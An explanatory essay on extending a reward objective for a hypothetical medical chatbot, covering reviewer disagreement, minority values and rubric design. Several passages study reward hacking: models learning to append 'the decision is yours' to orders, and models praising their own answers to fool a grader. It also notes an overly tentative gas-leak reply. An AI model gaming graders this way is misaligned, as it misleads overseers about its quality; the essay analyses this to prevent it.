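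Direct, practical suggestions had a μ of 0.39 and a τ of 0.22, so under the normal distribution about 4% of reviewers would dislike them. Avoiding discussion of food had a μ of 0.02 and a τ of 0.07, so hardly anyone cared either way.

The effect of emphasizing sustainability varied with reviewers' politics and country, and the effect of prose varied with age, gender and education. Knowing whether a reviewer preferred prose or lists helped predict that person's later choices, but it improved AUC by at most 1.1% after 16 conversations.

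### The data the model needs

**Several reviewers should judge each output.** If every reviewer sees different answers, a difference between two reviewers may come from the answers.

**Each reviewer should judge many outputs, and some of them twice.** With 20 informative pairs, the standard error of a reviewer's effect is at least 0.45, so a reviewer with no preference could easily seem to have one. With 100 pairs, it falls to about 0.2. Repeated judgments show how consistent a reviewer is, which limits how well anyone else could agree with them.

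In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, for example, people rated the same unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different people's ratings correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. People therefore had fairly stable views about who looked dominant, but they often disagreed with each other.

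In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022), Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov suggest that people agree more about qualities with clear physical signs. Shared judgments accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% in ratings of trustworthiness. By analogy, reviewers may agree on whether an answer gives an order but not on whether it is warm. Albohn and colleagues also warn that someone who rates everything higher may just use the scale differently. So if reviewers accept or reject answers one at a time, the model should include a separate term for each reviewer's strictness.

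**The company should test the result on new reviewers.** If τ is 1.5 and only ten people take part, the standard error of μ is at least 0.47, however many answers they judge. With 100 people, it can fall to 0.15. Movva and colleagues randomly split their most active reviewers into two halves and estimated τ in each. The two rankings of features by τ had a correlation of 0.77. The company should include some of its patients among the new reviewers, because μ describes only the kind of people who took part.

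### Idiosyncrasy and rationalization

Counting how many reviewers state a reason can't distinguish idiosyncrasies from rationalizations. An idiosyncrasy does cause one reviewer's choices, but many reviewers can give the same rationalization even though it caused none of their choices.

Suppose 60% of reviewers write that answers "decide for the patient", but when the company randomly edits answers to remove or insert orders, μ and τ are both close to zero. The complaint is probably a popular rationalization. Another reviewer complains about exclamation marks, which no other reviewer mentions. When the company randomly adds or removes them, this reviewer accepts 18 of 20 answers without them but only 4 of 20 with them. That complaint is sincere and accurate, but it gives the company little reason to change the answers for everyone.

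### Choices with no preference behind them

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al.) proposes a spectrum from responses with no preference behind them to responses that reflect genuine ones. The paper applies it to 44 cases from PRISM in which one person rated the same answer to the same question more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

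| Type of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no underlying preference | 25 | A routine greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference, formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact, caused by the task or careless reading | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the question rated 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen reviewers |
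| Genuine preference, not yet firm | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person rated 63 and 85 | Use it, and represent differences between people |

The researchers selected cases where people had contradicted themselves, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. In a wider set of 683 near-identical pairs, the two ratings were less than 15 points apart about 80% of the time. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of similar pairs, that figure was only 45%, so the true rate is unclear.

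Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks of whether a person answers consistently:

- when the same item returns later
- when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- when the order of presentation changes
- across different items that involve the same value

None of these would reveal that one reviewer takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because both reviewers could be perfectly consistent. Interviews can help reveal such differences.

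For routine work, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per reviewer. At a 5% rate, 15 repeats require 300 items. The median reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset completed only 26 conversations, so projects with many occasional reviewers would need to repeat a larger share.

### The 18.6% result

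To study the effect of inconsistency on majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

People with below-median ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. When the researchers filtered out the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests, so the inconsistency hadn't simply averaged out.

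But the ratio may also penalize good judgment. Someone who rates a question about the history of explosives as harmless and a request for a bomb recipe as extremely harmful has a higher variance within that theme than someone who reacts only to the word "explosives". In the chatbot's case, a doctor who accepts orders in emergencies and rejects them elsewhere could look inconsistent.

Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed people at random. In simulations with five raters per request, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency produces better reward models.

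### Reasons reviewers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, put more emphasis on genuine differences between people. They examined pairs of answers that several people had judged, and found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where every preference was slight. They then read samples of the disagreements and identified ten causes in four classes. One disagreement can have several causes.

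| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The AI's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
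| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. Standard reward models tended to strongly favor one answer even when people were split, despite being trained on every individual judgment. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying pairs of answers that people disagreed on.

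Each class of disagreement needs a different remedy. If reviewers disagree because the patient's question was unclear, the chatbot could ask what the patient meant. If they disagree about length, the company could offer a setting for it. If only one reviewer noticed an error, the others were wrong to accept the answer.

However, the researchers inferred these causes from the answers, without asking the people who had disagreed. Two answers may differ in length, but that doesn't explain the disagreement if one reviewer was choosing at random. The chatbot company can check by showing reviewers some pairs again. If two reviewers each make the same choice again, their disagreement is probably genuine. If their choices keep changing, a taxonomy of tastes will mistake noise for a difference in taste.

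### Rare reasons

Developers often keep only reasons that several people give, with good reason, because this filters out baseless complaints. Suppose 20 reviewers read an answer and each has a 5% chance of making a baseless complaint about its tone. There is a 64% chance that at least one will complain. If developers count the complaint only when at least three reviewers make it, the chance of a false alarm falls to 8%.

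Suppose instead that 5% of patients are hurt by that tone and always complain about it. A random group of 20 reviewers would again have only an 8% chance of producing at least three complaints, so the filter would usually discard this minority value as if it were noise.

The company can separate the two by having reviewers judge several answers with the same tone. Over ten such answers, baseless complaints would come from different people, and the chance that any of the 20 reviewers would make five or more is only about 0.1%. A reviewer who minds the tone would complain nearly every time. The company should count how many people give a reason and how reliably each repeats it, not just the number of remarks. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that people have persistent habits in how they write explanations, so a frequent phrase may come from one prolific reviewer. This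 method can't distinguish shared criteria from private ones in CoVal, because each participant-written criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it.

If the only doctor among 20 reviewers says that a dose is dangerous, the others' silence is hardly evidence that it is safe. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that human judgments can play: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority over what the system should do. He recommends choosing the role that suits each dimension of the annotation. For a dose, the company wants evidence, so it should check the medical facts. On how much say a patient should have in a decision, patients have a claim to authority that doctors don't.

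*VariErr NLI* (2024) shows how to check rare judgments without a vote. People labeled items in a language task and explained their labels, then reviewed their own and others' labels and explanations. A label counted as an error only if none of the people who had explained it still stood by their explanations. The chatbot company could check rare complaints the same way, although a reviewer can also stand by a mistake.

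### Reserving places for minority values

A majority vote can exclude a value that a minority sincerely and consistently holds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that when Anthropic drew up a constitution with members of the public, it kept the principles that a majority supported and set aside minority views.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative. Suppose 100 patients each write one sentence about how a medical chatbot should behave, and the company wants five principles. Each principle represents a fifth of the patients, so any 20 patients can claim one. The list is unfair if some group of 20 patients would all find the same unused principle closer to their views than anything on the list. In general, with n people and k principles, any group of at least n/k people can claim a principle.

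The standard k-means method gives no such guarantee. It minimizes total squared distance, so it may spend several principles on a large group with scattered views and make two smaller groups share one. A fair method works as follows:

1. Turn each statement and each possible principle into an embedding.
2. Draw a circle around every possible principle and expand all the circles at the same rate.
3. When a circle contains n/k unrepresented people, add its principle to the list and count those people as represented.
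4. Keep expanding the circles. Chosen principles also represent anyone their circles reach later.

A perfectly fair list doesn't always exist, but Chen and colleagues prove that this method comes within a factor of about 2.4. If any large enough group switched to any alternative principle, at least one member's distance would shrink by no more than that factor.

The guarantee doesn't protect groups smaller than n/k. With five principles, a group of 19 among 100 patients isn't protected, and neither is a lone expert. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because it stops outliers from claiming a place. The method also depends on how it measures distance. "Let me decide" and "decide for me" are about the same subject, so an embedding may place them close together even though they mean opposite things.

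*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) stresses that this kind of clustering represents people, not ideas. *Beyond Preferences* applied the method to PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave, but first split each statement into separate principles, so someone who listed six principles was counted six times. It then kept only the five clusters whose principles were most alike, so a group could have its own cluster and still have no principle in the final constitution.

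*Beyond Preferences* also advises against using the method on reasons for rejecting particular outputs, because those reasons depend on which outputs people happened to see. The chatbot company could instead apply the method to values that patients state in advance, with one point per patient, and then ask patients to approve the resulting list.

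## Adding a new dimension to the objective and checking the result

An unscored quality can influence reviewers' choices and appeal to nearly all of them but still be bad to reward. LMArena's voters, for example, preferred answers that went along with toxic requests. The medical chatbot's reviewers might love answers that promise a frightened patient that everything will be fine. More preference data won't settle whether a quality is good, so someone has to decide that before the company adds a dimension for it.

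### Deciding whether a preference deserves a place

The philosopher John Rawls gave the name reflective equilibrium to one account of how people can make such decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between judgments about particular cases and the principles we believe govern them. Norman Daniels developed a version that also includes background theories. When these judgments, principles and theories conflict, we can revise any of them.

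The exception for emergencies came from a firm judgment that corrected the principle of leaving decisions to the patient, but the principle can also correct judgments. Most reviewers might accept an answer that orders a woman to start taking statins, even though they rejected the prostate answer. If they can't name a relevant difference between the two, they have a reason to reconsider accepting the statin answer. Background theory supports objecting to the promise that everything will be fine, because medical ethics requires honesty with patients and a falsely reassured patient may skip a follow-up test.

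Some judgments count more than others. Knight explains in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls wanted to use "considered judgments", made in ideal circumstances and without errors. This standard excludes rejections that reviewers make when they are tired, such as after reviewing dozens of outputs in a day.

The main objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. Reviewers who all assume that elderly patients can't cope with choices could reach a stable set of judgments and principles. Paul Thagard, another philosopher, raised this worry and proposed identifying the goals of a practice and adopting the norms that best achieve them. But people also have to judge which goals matter. Knight argues that moral principles can't be derived from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to rely on human judgment. The company can still use part of Thagard's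 proposal by asking patients, months later, whether they understood their options and whether they regret their choice.

### What OpenAI changed after its public survey

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in 2025, after the survey that also supplied the CoVal data. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's rankings of answers with those of a reasoning model instructed to follow the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because the model had already been trained on human preference data.

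OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read people's responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the written justifications supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

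Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report these outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say explicitly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
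| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains the adopted wording, and one of its examples shows why the company resisted the second proposal. A 41-year-old father asks the AI to change his mind about a candidate. The AI should give him general arguments rather than ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they want to manipulate. Someone ranking four answers to one question has little reason to consider this risk.

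The third decision didn't last long. In October 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content for adults.

OpenAI was right to treat popularity as evidence but not as decisive. But a company that can cite wider risks can use them to dismiss any public judgment it dislikes, and OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants its final proposals. The chatbot company should show patients the proposed definition and publish its reasons when it rejects a popular proposal.

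### Writing a definition with examples

Graders need examples of the cases they are most likely to get wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually pairs a compliant response with a non-compliant one, often for a hard request near the boundary of a rule. In an example from the April 2025 Model Spec, a user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The non-compliant response is "You have orthostatic hypotension," while the compliant one gives the typical cause, mentions others and says when to see a doctor.

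The same document shows how caution about giving orders can go too far. Its recommended reply to someone who smells a gas leak is that they "might consider leaving the area immediately", which is much too tentative. The company's definition of "leaves the decision to the patient" therefore needs examples from emergencies:

| Situation | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High prostate result | Explains what would favor a repeat test, a scan or a biopsy, and asks what matters most to him | Meets it |
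| High prostate result | "The decision is yours, but book the biopsy this week." | Fails |
| Patient asks which option the chatbot would recommend | Recommends the scan, gives its reasons and says when a biopsy would be better | Meets it |
| Sudden chest pain | "Call an ambulance now." | Not applicable |

### Choosing a measure that stock phrases can't satisfy

The new dimension has a weight of 0.2, and accuracy, completeness and clarity now have weights of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If the measure is poorly designed, for example if the grader checks only whether an answer says the choice belongs to the patient, optimization will produce answers like the second response in the table.

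| Answer | Old dimensions | New dimension, careless measure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the biopsy | 10, 9, 9 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Orders the biopsy, but adds "the decision is yours" | 10, 9, 9 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Explains what would favor each option and asks him | 10, 8, 9 | 9 | 9.2 |

The stock phrase adds 1.4 points and takes up almost no space, so the answer that only appears to give the man a choice scores higher than the one that does. Training would soon teach the model to end every answer with the phrase.

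*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a similar problem with real rubrics. Models learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader into marking the advice as relevant.

It would be better for the grader to ask whether the answer treats more than one option as open and gives the patient what he needs to choose between them. Under that question, the answer that only pretends to offer a choice scores 2 on the new dimension and 8.0 overall, well below the 9.2 overall for the answer that offers a real one. The company can test any measure by adding "the decision is yours" to 50 answers that give orders. If their scores rise, the measure isn't ready. The company should also test answers that list options endlessly without recommending one, even when the patient asks, since that is the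 other easy way to look respectful.

### Setting the weight

Reviewers' choices can narrow down the weight of the new dimension. Let v be that weight, with the old weights reduced proportionally so that the total stays the same.

| Choice | Accepted answer: old score, new dimension | Rejected answer: old score, new dimension | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0, 8 | 9.0, 3 | v is more than 0.17 |
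| Second | 9.2, 4 | 7.2, 9 | v is less than 0.29 |

For the first choice, the accepted answer totals 8 for any weight v, and the rejected answer totals 9 − 6v, so the accepted answer scores higher only if v is greater than one sixth. Setting v = 0.2 fits both choices.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this approach on 80 evaluators from the MultiPref dataset, using one to eight early choices from each person to limit the possible weights. The method could detect when no weights fitted someone's choices, but weights that did fit still needed a separate check for errors on new comparisons. The company should therefore test the weight of 0.2 on choices it hasn't used.

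### Refining a rubric on the best answers

Once the company optimizes again, the new measure has to work on answers that are already very good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why. In a standard model of training, the chance that the trained system gives an answer is proportional to

original chance × e^(score / β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimization. If the original answers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, answers from the top tenth will make up about 63% of what the trained system produces. Mistakes in ranking the worst answers hardly matter by comparison. In the paper's calculations, a score that ranks only the top 10% correctly can do nearly as well as a perfect one, though this assumes that bad answers never get into the top group. An omitted value can put them there.

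GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the question alone. After a pool of answers is scored with that rubric, GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers. It then adds or refines criteria, and the process repeats with the new top two.

The researchers used the resulting rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version.

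| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Correct rankings of strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one pair from a good model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a better model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

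The last column counts ties as wrong, so 40.3% doesn't mean the initial rubric was worse than guessing. With longer training, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the method captures GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench, which uses expert-curated rubrics, provides some outside support, as the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one.

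The method also seems better at splitting existing dimensions than at finding omitted values. In one medical example, it separated two tied answers by requiring a mention of urgent imaging, which the chatbot company would count under completeness. Only 0.5% of the refinements in the health domain concerned tone or communication quality. The company could adapt the method by comparing top-scoring answers that people accepted with those they rejected, so that people's judgments determine which differences to look for.

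### Adding criteria during training

A rubric refined before training can't cover every trick the model will learn, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training. For each question, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. It then writes weighted criteria for differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover, though it can also reply that nothing is missing. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric.

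In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even one padded with irrelevant chemistry. Comparing that answer with a cleaner one exposes the padding. Some of the new criteria explicitly discouraged overlong lists and needless detail.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often a model judge preferred its answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone, 48.1% with criteria added from single answers, and 55.0% with criteria added by comparing answers with the previous step's. After an adjustment for length, the comparison method's improvement over human-written rubrics shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4 (28.0% to 30.4%), so much of it may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions,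 accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

The paper also proves that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, which is a good reason to add genuine ones. But the proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are genuine and correctly weighted, and in the experiments no person confirmed that the differences o3-mini found were worth rewarding. For the chatbot, a person should approve new criteria before they affect training.

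### Checking with fresh reviewers

The score for leaving decisions to patients will almost certainly rise after training, because the company is now optimizing it. The company should instead check whether reviewers reject fewer answers. To do this, it should train one chatbot on the new objective and another for just as long on the old one, then mix their top-scoring answers and send them for review. The reviewers should be people who supplied none of the original explanations, because a definition built from those explanations may fit only the original reviewers' tastes.

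Here is a plausible result, with 400 answers from each chatbot and one new reviewer per answer:

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for any reason | 50% | 38% |
| "Decides for the patient" | 22% | 6% |
| "Won't give a straight answer" | 2% | 9% |
| "Cold" | 10% | 14% |
| Medical error | 4% | 4% |

Total rejections fell by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19, and the original complaint became much rarer. But the rise in complaints about evasive answers is also too large to attribute to chance. The company has fixed one fault partly by creating another, so it should revise the definition before releasing the chatbot.

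The rise in complaints about coldness is harder to interpret, because the new answers may be colder or reviewers may have started noticing coldness once the orders were gone. Separate raters can score the old and new answers for warmth without deciding whether to accept them. If both sets are equally warm, the new objective didn't make the answers colder, though it may have revealed warmth as the next candidate dimension.

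The company should repeat the comparison at several points during training. If the new dimension's score keeps rising after complaints stop falling, the chatbot has probably learned a stock phrase or some other shortcut.

### When to stop adding dimensions

Each added dimension proportionally reduces the weights on the existing ones. If the company adds five dimensions one after another, each with a weight of 0.2, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.16. A reasonable rule is to stop when the best remaining candidate neither predicts held-out choices better nor reduces new reviewers' rejections by some margin chosen in advance.

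The objective may still be incomplete when reviewers stop giving new reasons for rejecting top-scoring answers. If they read 300 of these answers and always mention a fault when they see it, a fault that occurs in 1% of answers still has about a 5% chance of going unreported. If they mention it only half the time, a fault that occurs in 2% of answers, or 20,000 in a million, has the same chance of going unreported.

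Reviewers would miss some faults no matter how large the sample was. If every answer ignores the cost of treatment, reviewers may never think of cost. If the chatbot steers most patients to the same clinic, each answer can look fine by itself. Reviewers who are all healthy may not notice what frightens someone who is ill.

The objective can also become less complete without anyone changing it. Stronger optimization may remove a quality that the chatbot used to have without being scored for it, such as a habit of mentioning second opinions. AutoLibra similarly added metrics for the puzzle game as each improved agent revealed new faults. The company should therefore keep sending a small sample of top-scoring answers to new reviewers, and return to full reviews whenever it changes the model, starts serving a new group of patients or receives a complaint that doesn't fit any existing category.
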